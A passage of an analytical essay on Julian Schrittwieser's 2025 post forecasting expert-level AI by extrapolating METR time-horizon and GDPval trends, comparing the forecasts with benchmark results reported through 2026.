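# Schrittwieser's "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again": forecasting expert-level AI from trend lines

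## What the post argued

*Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* is a short blog post about forecasting progress in artificial intelligence, published on 27 September 2025 by Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. He thought commentators were misjudging AI much as they had misjudged Covid-19 in early 2020, by looking at the current situation and ignoring the rate of growth. He used two published sets of measurements to forecast that AI would work full days on its own by mid-2026, match experts in many industries by the end of that year, and often outperform them by the end of 2027.

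Schrittwieser joined Anthropic in October 2024 after ten years at Google DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaGo and its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. On The Stack Overflow Podcast, he described AlphaGo as the first program to beat professional Go players, "many years before many people expected this". He was also first author of *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), which presented a program that mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without knowing their rules in advance.

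### The talk of a bubble

The post responded to doubts about AI progress that had grown over the summer of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and many users found it a smaller step than they had expected. Lichtenberg (2025), in *'It's almost tragic'*, recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then admitted the company had botched the release and spoke of a bubble at a dinner with reporters. An MIT survey then reported that 95% of corporate AI pilots were failing, and a sell-off cut the value of the S&P 500 by $1 trillion. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had written in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", called GPT-5 underwhelming and felt vindicated.

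By 9 September, worries about a bubble were "at a fever pitch", according to Kahn (2025) in *Is the AI bubble about to burst?*. Kahn thought the headline of the MIT survey was somewhat misleading but found other reasons for concern. In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of larger firms using AI had fallen from 13.5% to about 12% in two months. The investor Harrison Kupperman estimated that AI companies would need another $40 billion of revenue a year just to cover the depreciation of the data centers they were planning for 2025. He thought AI was then earning $15 to $20 billion in total. In Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers, the share who saw a bubble in AI stocks rose from 41% in September to 54% in October, according to *Is the AI industry in a bubble?*.

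The debate mixed two claims, that investors had paid too much for AI companies and that the models had stopped getting much better. A person can believe either without the other. Railways, for example, were a lasting advance, but their early investors still lived through a crash. Schrittwieser opened with the word "bubble", but his evidence is almost all about whether the models were still improving, and none of it addresses Kupperman's arithmetic.

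### Exponential growth and the two measurements

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Suppose that AI models can complete tasks of one hour, and that this length doubles every seven months. It reaches two hours after seven months, four after fourteen and eight after twenty-one. With linear growth of one hour every seven months, it would reach two, three and four hours. The gap is small at first, but after ten periods exponential growth gives 1,024 hours and linear growth gives eleven. In general, a quantity that starts at *H*₀ and has doubling time *d* reaches *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*) after time *t*.

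Schrittwieser uses trend extrapolation, which extends a past pattern of growth without modelling its causes. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up multiplies the quantity by a constant, which is why Schrittwieser talks about "straight lines on graphs". Kucharski's *Exponentially counterintuitive* estimates doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage growth per period. A doubling time of seven months therefore means growth of roughly 10% a month, which a casual user could easily miss from one month to the next.

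Schrittwieser uses two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. The first, from the nonprofit METR, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it has a given chance of completing, usually 50%. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled human. The second, OpenAI's GDPval, gives models work tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced people in those fields compare the results with a human professional's without knowing which is which.

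### The argument, step by step

Schrittwieser wrote informally, but the reasoning comes apart into four premises and a conclusion.

1. Observers judge AI by the mistakes it makes now, and infer that it will never do the work at a human level. Or they try two successive models, notice little difference in conversation, and infer that progress has stalled.
2. METR found that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months, and newer models have kept to that trend since.
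3. GDPval shows strong and improving performance in many occupations, so the progress extends beyond software.
4. Improvement this consistent, over many years and many industries, would be "extremely surprising" if it suddenly stopped.
5. Therefore the best forecast for the next year or two comes from extending the lines.

Schrittwieser began with the mistakes he thought other people were making about AI, and compared them to reactions to Covid. He recalled that politicians and journalists kept treating the pandemic as a remote or local problem long after the growth in cases had made its scale plain. Even if he was right about the psychology, that is no reason to expect AI to keep improving, because people can reason badly and still reach the right conclusion. The forecasts have to rest on the measurements. His criticism also wouldn't apply to a sceptic who had studied the benchmarks closely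 and still expected a slowdown.

Schrittwieser checked METR's trend against newer models. When METR published the trend, the best model in its study was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of about an hour. By late September 2025 that model was seven months old, which is exactly one doubling time. If the trend had held, the newest models should have had time horizons of about two hours. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did, landing slightly above the trend line. This was a real test because METR had drawn the line before those models came out. But it covered only one doubling, which is enough to count against claims made that summer that progress had plateaued, but too little to settle how the curve behaves over several more.

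Schrittwieser used GDPval to answer an objection he had raised himself. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, which engineers at AI companies know best and have strong reasons to train their models on, so the trend might hold only for programming. The GDPval results made that harder to believe. GPT-5 came close to matching the professionals, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, though slightly older, came closer still. Schrittwieser cited Claude's result as evidence that the curve was not levelling off, and he attributed GPT-5's lower score to OpenAI's decision to build it with consumers in mind. He also praised OpenAI for publishing a test on which a rival's model did best.

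The argument is loosest in its premise about sudden stops. The premise concerns exponential improvement over many years and across many industries, but neither measurement shows both. METR's series covers many years, but chiefly in software. GDPval covers many industries, but its trend line spanned little more than a year of OpenAI's models, and its scores cannot keep doubling because they cannot pass 100%. A reader therefore has to assume that fields such as law and nursing administration have a long history of improvement similar to software's. That is plausible, since the same general-purpose models do all of this work, but nobody had measured it.

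### The three forecasts

From what he called a "relatively conservative" extrapolation, Schrittwieser drew three dated predictions:

- By mid-2026, models will be able to "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)".
- Before the end of 2026, at least one model will "match the performance of human experts across many industries".
- By the end of 2027, models will "frequently outperform experts on many tasks".

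Kucharski recommends writing down what one expects of an exponential process and comparing it with what happens, because people who fail to imagine the growth also tend to forget that they failed. Schrittwieser wrote down his expectations with dates but didn't define his terms, and whether his predictions count as correct depends a good deal on those definitions.

The post forecast that models would be able to work autonomously for a full day. Because this follows a discussion of METR's data, it most naturally means that some model's 50% time horizon would reach eight hours by about the end of June 2026. METR's horizon measures how long a task would take a skilled person, however long the model spends on it. A model with an eight-hour horizon would still fail half of the eight-hour tasks it attempted, and few employers would say such a worker could put in a full day unsupervised. The forecast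 would be much harder to meet if it required 80% or 95% reliability. It would be easier if a model only had to keep running for eight hours by the clock. On that reading it came true almost at once, since Anthropic reported a 30-hour run when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5, two days after the post appeared.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Reaching eight hours would take a little over 1.8 more doublings. At METR's headline rate of one doubling every seven months, models would get there around the start of September 2026. Getting there by the end of June would require a doubling time of about six months. The forecast therefore assumed somewhat faster growth than METR's headline rate, and calling it "conservative" is fair only if one thinks the pace had recently picked up.

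GDPval is an obvious way to test the prediction of expert parity. The prediction could count as correct if, by 31 December 2026, graders judge the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in at least half of the comparisons. But "match" could also mean at least as many wins as losses, which is stricter because ties no longer count in the model's favor. "Many industries" might mean five of GDPval's nine sectors or nearly all of them, and a high average can include fields in which the model does badly. Ordinary readers probably took the prediction more broadly, to mean that AI could do the experts' *jobs*. A job includes finding out what the client wants, remembering last month's decisions and answering for mistakes. A model could reach parity on a benchmark of separate work products without being able to do any of these.

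The 2027 forecast is the vaguest. "Frequently" has no threshold, and "many tasks" is a weaker condition than "many industries". Graders in September 2025 already preferred the best model's work to the professional's in a substantial minority of comparisons, so a generous judge could have called the forecast true on the day Schrittwieser made it. It is a substantial prediction only if it means something like outright wins in more than half of comparisons, in most occupations. He presumably meant something close to this, since he placed it a year after parity. The forecast would then fail if models matched the professionals but did not go on to surpass them.

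### How much the post claims

The closing paragraphs make a modest claim and a much larger one. The modest claim is that trends which have held for years will probably hold for one or two more. A reader need only doubt that progress is about to stop to accept this, and the post gives decent grounds for that doubt. The larger claim is that extending straight lines on graphs will probably predict the future "even better than most actual domain experts". Supporting it would require comparing many extrapolations with many expert forecasts, including cases where the trend changed, and a rule for choosing which line to extend. Schrittwieser offered Covid and METR's seven months. The post's dated forecasts don't depend on the larger claim and wouldn't prove it if they came true.

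He also gave no causal model, error bars or probabilities. Without error bars, readers cannot tell how late an eight-hour model would have to be before the trend counted as broken. The lack of a causal model matters more. Time horizons have grown while companies rapidly increased their spending on chips, data centers and researchers. If investors pulled back and that spending fell, capabilities might grow more slowly too, even if the trend had held until then. The extrapolation therefore depends partly on whether AI is a financial bubble, a question the post set aside.

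Schrittwieser referred readers to two longer works for a fuller picture. One is a report by the research group Epoch AI on what AI might look like in 2030 if investment and computing power keep growing. The other is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. Both go well beyond his own method. *AI 2027* in particular depends on AI improving AI, a feedback loop that a straight trend line leaves out, so a reader can accept every forecast in the post and still reject the scenario.

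### What he added in October 2025

Schrittwieser wrote on X that, as a researcher at a frontier lab, he was often surprised by how little public discussions reflected current progress. He discussed the theme in October on the MAD Podcast with the investor Matt Turck, who named the episode after the post and opened it with the line "We're not seeing any slowdown." Schrittwieser said in the interview that models could do tasks twice as long every three or four months.

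That is much faster than METR's seven-month doubling time. Over two years, a two-hour time horizon would grow to roughly 22 hours if it doubled every seven months, 128 hours if it doubled every four months, and 512 hours if it doubled every three. All three trends are exponential and look straight on a logarithmic chart, so the advice to extend the line leaves open a more than twentyfold difference in the result. With a doubling time of three to four months, models would have reached the full-day horizon in the post's forecast between late January and mid-March 2026.

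In the interview, Schrittwieser also said he expected language models to produce something in science comparable to AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. That move looked like a mistake to expert commentators but later proved brilliant. According to the commentator in Learning Library's video about the interview, *AI’s Exponential Rise Defies Bubble Narrative*, Schrittwieser expected a breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize around 2027 or 2028. Neither METR's tasks nor GDPval's measure scientific originality, so this prediction rests on his judgment as a researcher rather than on either trend line.

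The same commentator says Schrittwieser had internal data pointing to a tenfold rise in productivity within 18 months. The post's forecasts include no such figure, and METR and OpenAI had already published all the measurements it used. Relying on published data is a strength of the post, because Schrittwieser works at Anthropic and has an obvious interest in how the public sees AI. Readers who distrust him for that reason can check the charts themselves. He does not appear to have published his own assessment of how the forecasts have fared.

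## The first trend: how long a task AI can complete

Schrittwieser bases his forecast of AI working full days on a chart that METR first published in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They wanted to compare GPT-2, released in 2019, with the models of 2025 on one scale. Ordinary benchmarks can't do this because a test hard enough for the newer models is far too hard for the older ones, so they expressed a model's ability in human working time.

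### How METR measures a time horizon

The researchers assembled 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take a person between one minute and 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour machine learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. The remaining 66 take a few seconds each, and METR wrote them so that it could measure early models at all. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips.

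METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts, an average that reduces the effect of one very slow attempt. Researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that nobody had timed. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

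Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. To summarise the decline, METR fits a logistic curve for each model:

*p* = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a human time *t*, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit yields *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The parameter *β* measures how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

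GPT-5's horizon at 50% success, for example, was 2 hours 17 minutes. In the original study, horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. If GPT-5's was five times shorter, the curve implies an 80% chance of completing a task of about 27 minutes and roughly a 25% chance of completing one of eight hours.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, while that of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was 110 minutes. Across all the models, the fitted horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single model's horizon, since a batch of unusually easy tasks would raise every model's result together. They also saw signs of acceleration, as o3 was well above the line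 and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days.

### When the line reaches eight hours

How soon models would cover the 1.8 doublings between GPT-5 and an eight-hour horizon depends on the doubling time. Counting from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 gives these dates:

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Eight hours reached |
|---|---|---|
| 240 days | Slow end of METR's interval | Mid-October 2026 |
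| 7 months | METR's headline rate | Late August 2026 |
| 6 months | Rate that "mid-2026" requires | Around 1 July 2026 |
| 166 days | Fast end of METR's interval | Early June 2026 |
| 143 days | METR's 2024 models alone | Late April 2026 |
| 4 months | Slower rate Schrittwieser gave in October 2025 | Mid-March 2026 |

Mid-2026 was therefore within the margin of error of METR's original trend. Giving more weight to recent models would have moved the forecast to spring 2026.

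### What METR measured in 2026

By November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, as quoted in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and METR first estimated its horizon at about 14.5 hours. The estimate fell to about 12 hours in March, when METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting (listed in the updates to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

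That number is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks, that many of the figures for how long those tasks take people are guesses, and that the best models now solve most of the suite. The low end is below eight hours, so this one measurement doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 passed that mark. It is better evidence about the pace of progress. At 12 hours, horizons had doubled every two and a half months since GPT-5, and even 5.3 hours would mean doubling about every five months.

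In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The benchmark was close to saturation, the point at which it no longer separates the best models.

METR also changed its tasks between the forecast and the outcome. Most of the tasks that determined the original horizons took people eight hours or less, as METR explains in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so in January it added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones. GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes comes from the old suite and Opus 4.6's 12 hours from the new one, and METR acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition". On the new suite, horizons have grown about tenfold a year, against roughly threefold before 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post. Some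 of this apparent acceleration may come from the change of tasks.

The new suite was also weakest on long tasks, which mattered most to the forecast. METR had measured human times for only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Cost is one reason it didn't measure more. Another LessWrong post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist labor and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

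METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Most of the human times were again estimates.

Results were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design evaluations that its own researchers could use, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model a year earlier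 had been clearly below it. METR has too few such tasks to fit a trend.

### Why an eight-hour horizon is not a day's work

METR says in its FAQ that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs or work alone for eight hours. A model that succeeds at a task usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

A 50% success rate is also far from dependable. At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.6's horizon was only a little over an hour. But failure depends partly on the task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who learned which tasks the model could reliably complete could get much more out of it than one who knew only its average success rate, as long as someone checked the work during the learning period.

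METR compares AI with professionals who had never seen the project before, so an eight-hour task is what a new hire or freelancer could do in a day. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of real fixes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. At that ratio, a maintainer could do a contractor's eight hours of work in 27 to 96 minutes. Closing such a gap between contractors and maintainers would take 2.3 to 4.2 more doublings, or 16 to 29 months at METR's original rate and 8 to 15 months at the latest one.

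METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with complete instructions, no need to consult anyone, and results that a program can score. Code can pass every automatic test and still be something no colleague would accept. The models did substantially worse when METR's researchers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on such tests.

In a follow-up study of domains beyond software, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A model with an eight-hour horizon in programming might have a horizon of a few minutes in another kind of work.

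### Objections to the chart

Nathan Witkin, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, criticises the tasks as unrealistic and the human sample as small and biased. The sample is small, since the original study used 286 successful human attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, or three or four for each task that METR timed. It is also biased in both directions, because using newcomers makes tasks look longer than they would be for a regular employee, and leaving out the failed attempts, about half the total, probably makes the hard tasks look shorter than they are.

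These errors affect the level of the trend more than its slope. If every estimate of how long humans take were twice too long, correcting them would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged, so models would reach the forecast eight-hour horizon one doubling time later. Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the model works. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves. That is a reasonable answer to Witkin about the trend, but a weaker one about whether a model can do a day's work, which depends on the level.

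Another worry is that companies train for exactly these tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that then determined the best models' horizons, and that most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises. Solving one or two more would raise a model's horizon noticeably, and OpenAI had said it was training its coding models in those skills. With the longer suite of 2026, horizons depend less on a handful of tasks, but the subjects are still the ones AI companies care about most.

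Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to drawing general conclusions about AI from a graph of software tasks. METR agrees that the horizons don't transfer to other kinds of work, but it is less clear whether the growth rate does. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. The method itself works poorly in some fields. METR found that, for questions about videos, the time a person needs is a bad guide to whether a model will succeed, so a time horizon means little there.

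The most careful statistical criticism is Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), which reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equally big on the chart. Their model predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the standard one on all 12 of their measures.

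This hardly affects Schrittwieser's first forecast. GPT-5 was already past the flat stretch, so the doublings from two hours to eight were not the easy ones. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time beyond the 30 hours that METR's suite covers. Forecasting month-long tasks requires assuming that it will.

### Time horizons inside the AI companies

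In November 2026 it became possible to compare the chart with data from real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. He calculated that the 80%-success horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one inside Google. Faisal gives the internal horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam concluded that such charts badly exaggerate both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

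Naam took the long horizons in this comparison from estimates, not from METR's measurements. The estimates convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, into METR-style horizons. Using 80% horizons also widens the gap, because researchers sometimes assign work that turns out to be badly specified or impossible. A modest share of such tasks can cut an 80% horizon to minutes while lowering the 50% horizon much less.

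A simpler check uses OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in which agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks handed to them in October that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably between two and three hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is about ten times as long, a gap that is much smaller than Naam's but still large. Results also varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running finished models.

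Naam is less convincing on the rate of improvement. The agents' success on two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March, so it doubled in seven months. If success falls with task length about as steeply as it did in METR's original data, the horizon a little more than tripled, doubling about every four months. This is a rough calculation, and the mix of tasks that researchers hand over has surely changed. Naam also found much slower growth at 80% success between June and October. But at 50% success, OpenAI's figures are consistent with horizons that are much shorter on real work than on the benchmark but grow at a similar speed.

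### Whether the first forecast came true

If "full days" means a 50% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks, the forecast came true, probably in February 2026, about five months early. The wide interval around Opus 4.6 leaves some doubt about the month. The result is similar on the harder tasks in the November update, where counting back from 27 hours at 3.6 months per doubling puts the eight-hour mark around May. However, Schrittwieser was right about the threshold because growth sped up, not because the seven-month doubling trend in his post held.

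Most readers would have taken "autonomously work for full days" to mean that someone could give an AI an ordinary day's work and leave it alone. In that sense, the forecast for mid-2026 was wrong. The best evidence for it came in September, when OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the intern worked under human direction, and a month later OpenAI's agents were still failing more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. By mid-2026, AI could often finish a day-long programming task if someone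 had specified it completely and could check the result automatically, but few people have jobs made up of such tasks.

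## The second measurement: AI against professionals in 44 occupations

OpenAI released GDPval two days before Schrittwieser's post, and he used it to show that progress went beyond software. Only five of the 220 tasks that experts graded come from software developers. The rest come from lawyers, nurses, estate agents, film editors and others.

### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it includes the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mainly digital if OpenAI's GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital. People in the 44 selected occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

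Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation, and at least three people reviewed each task. A task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished product the professional made. The published results cover 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. The professionals estimated that half of the 220 would take them five hours or less and that the longest would take 100 hours.

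The *GDPval* conference poster reproduces a task for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The concierges book stays on the property for incoming members who are buying or building a house there. The model has to produce a PDF guide that shows a colleague how to enter a booking step by step, with screenshots and a professional layout. It receives two Word files, one with the steps and one with the screenshots. An experienced concierge then ranks the model's guide against a human concierge's, without knowing which is which, and explains the choice. Because the files already supply the procedure and the screenshots, the graders are mostly judging whether the guide is complete, accurate and easy to use.

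A comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model answered all 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each answer, for 1,980 comparisons per model. Two graders judging the same answer agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. Coin tosses would agree 50% of the time, so the experts' preferences differed a good deal. With so few tasks, a gap of a few points between two models means little.

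The blinding was also imperfect. Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok, Claude often wrote in the first person, and OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes. A grader who knew these habits could sometimes have guessed the source.

### How close "almost matching" was

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best win-or-tie rate in September 2025, at 47.6%. GPT-5's rate was 38.8%. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), GPT-5 clearly won 35.5% of comparisons, which leaves 3.3% ties. It lost the other 61.2%, so Schrittwieser was generous to call its performance close to human.

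Ties also put a 50% win-or-tie rate below parity. Suppose two equally good professionals tie in a share *t* of comparisons. Each wins (1 − *t*)/2 outright, so each has a win-or-tie rate of (1 + *t*)/2. With 20% ties, equal workers would both score 60%, and a model at 50% would win 30% of comparisons and lose 50%. GPT-5 tied so rarely that this hardly mattered in September 2025, but it matters for later models.

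Win rates also don't measure how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review a sample of GPT-5's losing answers. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". The experts rated about 29% of the answers bad or catastrophic. About 3% of the answers were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In 23% of cases, they thought the model had done better than the professional after all. If the sample was typical, roughly one GPT-5 answer in 50 was catastrophic, and few employers would keep a professional with that record, however good their other work was.

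### What the trend line could support

Schrittwieser's argument is about exponential growth, but Patwardhan and colleagues describe improvement on GDPval as "roughly linear". GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, scored 12.5%, and GPT-5, released about 15 months later, scored 39%. That is a gain of a little under two points a month.

The scores look more like Schrittwieser's other chart when converted into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which, unlike percentages, have no ceiling. GPT-4o's odds of winning or tying were about 1 to 7 and GPT-5's were about 5 to 8, so the odds doubled roughly every seven months. The resemblance to METR's doubling time is probably a coincidence. Four models from one company over 15 months are too little data to tell whether the odds grew exponentially or the percentages grew linearly.

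Even this short series seemed to flatten at the end. OpenAI's o3 scored 35.2%, so GPT-5 added less than four points in nearly four months, about half the earlier pace. Schrittwieser attributed this to GPT-5's consumer focus and pointed to Opus 4.1's higher score. But the paper's results suggest that the cause was formatting. GPT-5 was especially strong on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors, with stray black squares in more than half of its PDFs. A prompt telling it to check its work and layout raised its win rate by five points, enough to close more than half of its gap to Claude.

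Claude's lead depended heavily on presentation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 48% on PowerPoint files but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 had 22%. OpenAI had also run Claude through the Claude app so that it could use a new file-creation feature. Opus 4.1's result shows that OpenAI's models were not the limit of what AI could do that summer, but it is weak evidence about the shape of a curve.

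The evidence that progress extends beyond software holds up better. General-purpose models tripled their score in 15 months on work from nine sectors, very little of it programming. The strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, though every model did badly in some other sectors.

### Scores after the post

OpenAI's trend line turned out to be too low. A straight line from GPT-4o through GPT-5 gives about 46% in December 2025 and just under 70% at the end of 2026, but GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on 11 December 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports a score of 83.0% in March 2026, and its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% in April.

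| Model | Score published | Wins or ties | Clear wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 38.8% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 70.9% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 74.1% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | – |

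OpenAI called GPT-5.2 "our first model" at or above expert level, which covers only its own models, so a rival's may have passed 50% earlier that autumn. More than half of GPT-5.2's 32-point gain over GPT-5 in combined wins and ties came from ties, which rose from 3% of comparisons to 21%. But GPT-5.2 also won more comparisons than it lost (49.8% to 29.1%), which is a stricter test than passing 50% with ties included.

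By spring the benchmark was nearly saturated. GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's option for harder questions, scored 82.3%, slightly below the ordinary GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, no longer compares results with those of professionals. It instead gives scores on GDPval-AA, a version that rates models against each other on the Elo scale used in chess. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* calls GDPval "notably absent" from GPT-6 Astra's launch materials.

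Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1866 points, on a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. By the usual Elo formula, Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with that model. The ratings don't compare either model with professionals such as lawyers or nurses. The latest published scores that make that comparison are from April.

### Training for the test

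Schrittwieser's post has a footnote on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops measuring well once people make it a target. GDPval is vulnerable to this because OpenAI designs the test, competes on it and has published the prompts and files for all 220 graded tasks. OpenAI also gave an experimental version of GPT-5 extra training to see whether its GDPval score would rise, and the score rose, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). With GPT-5.4, OpenAI put "a particular focus" on spreadsheets, presentations and documents, the products that GDPval tasks most often require.

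A model that makes better spreadsheets has improved in a way customers value. But some of the rise from 71% to 83% may reflect better presentation more than better professional judgment, and the overall score can't separate the two.

### Why parity on GDPval is not parity at work

OpenAI acknowledges that GDPval gives the model only one attempt, with no chance to question a client or revise its work. The tasks also exclude physical work, proprietary software, communication with other people and anything that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the context. Models also won less often on longer tasks.

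Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), published in February, took the criticism further. GPT-5.2 had reached parity with experts on GDPval, yet AI's effects on the economy remained muted, so the benchmark was failing as an early sign of automation. Its author, an Epoch employee, blamed the clean, self-contained tasks that benchmarks need and tried AI on three tasks from Epoch's own work:

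- Claude Code rebuilt the web interface of an economic model. The site worked, but many of its predictions were badly wrong.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, the author would still rather have started again.
- ChatGPT Atlas moved a finished article from Google Docs to the publishing platform Substack. It copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

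Slow economic effects by February 2026 are weak evidence of what the models could do because, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out, electricity and computers took decades to spread through businesses. The three trials are stronger evidence, though one person chose them to be difficult and spent at most an hour on each. Moving an article is a dull two-hour chore that nobody would call expert work, and GDPval leaves out tasks of this kind.

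GDPval's own figures help to explain the muted effects. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a task takes if a professional tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the work when it isn't good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

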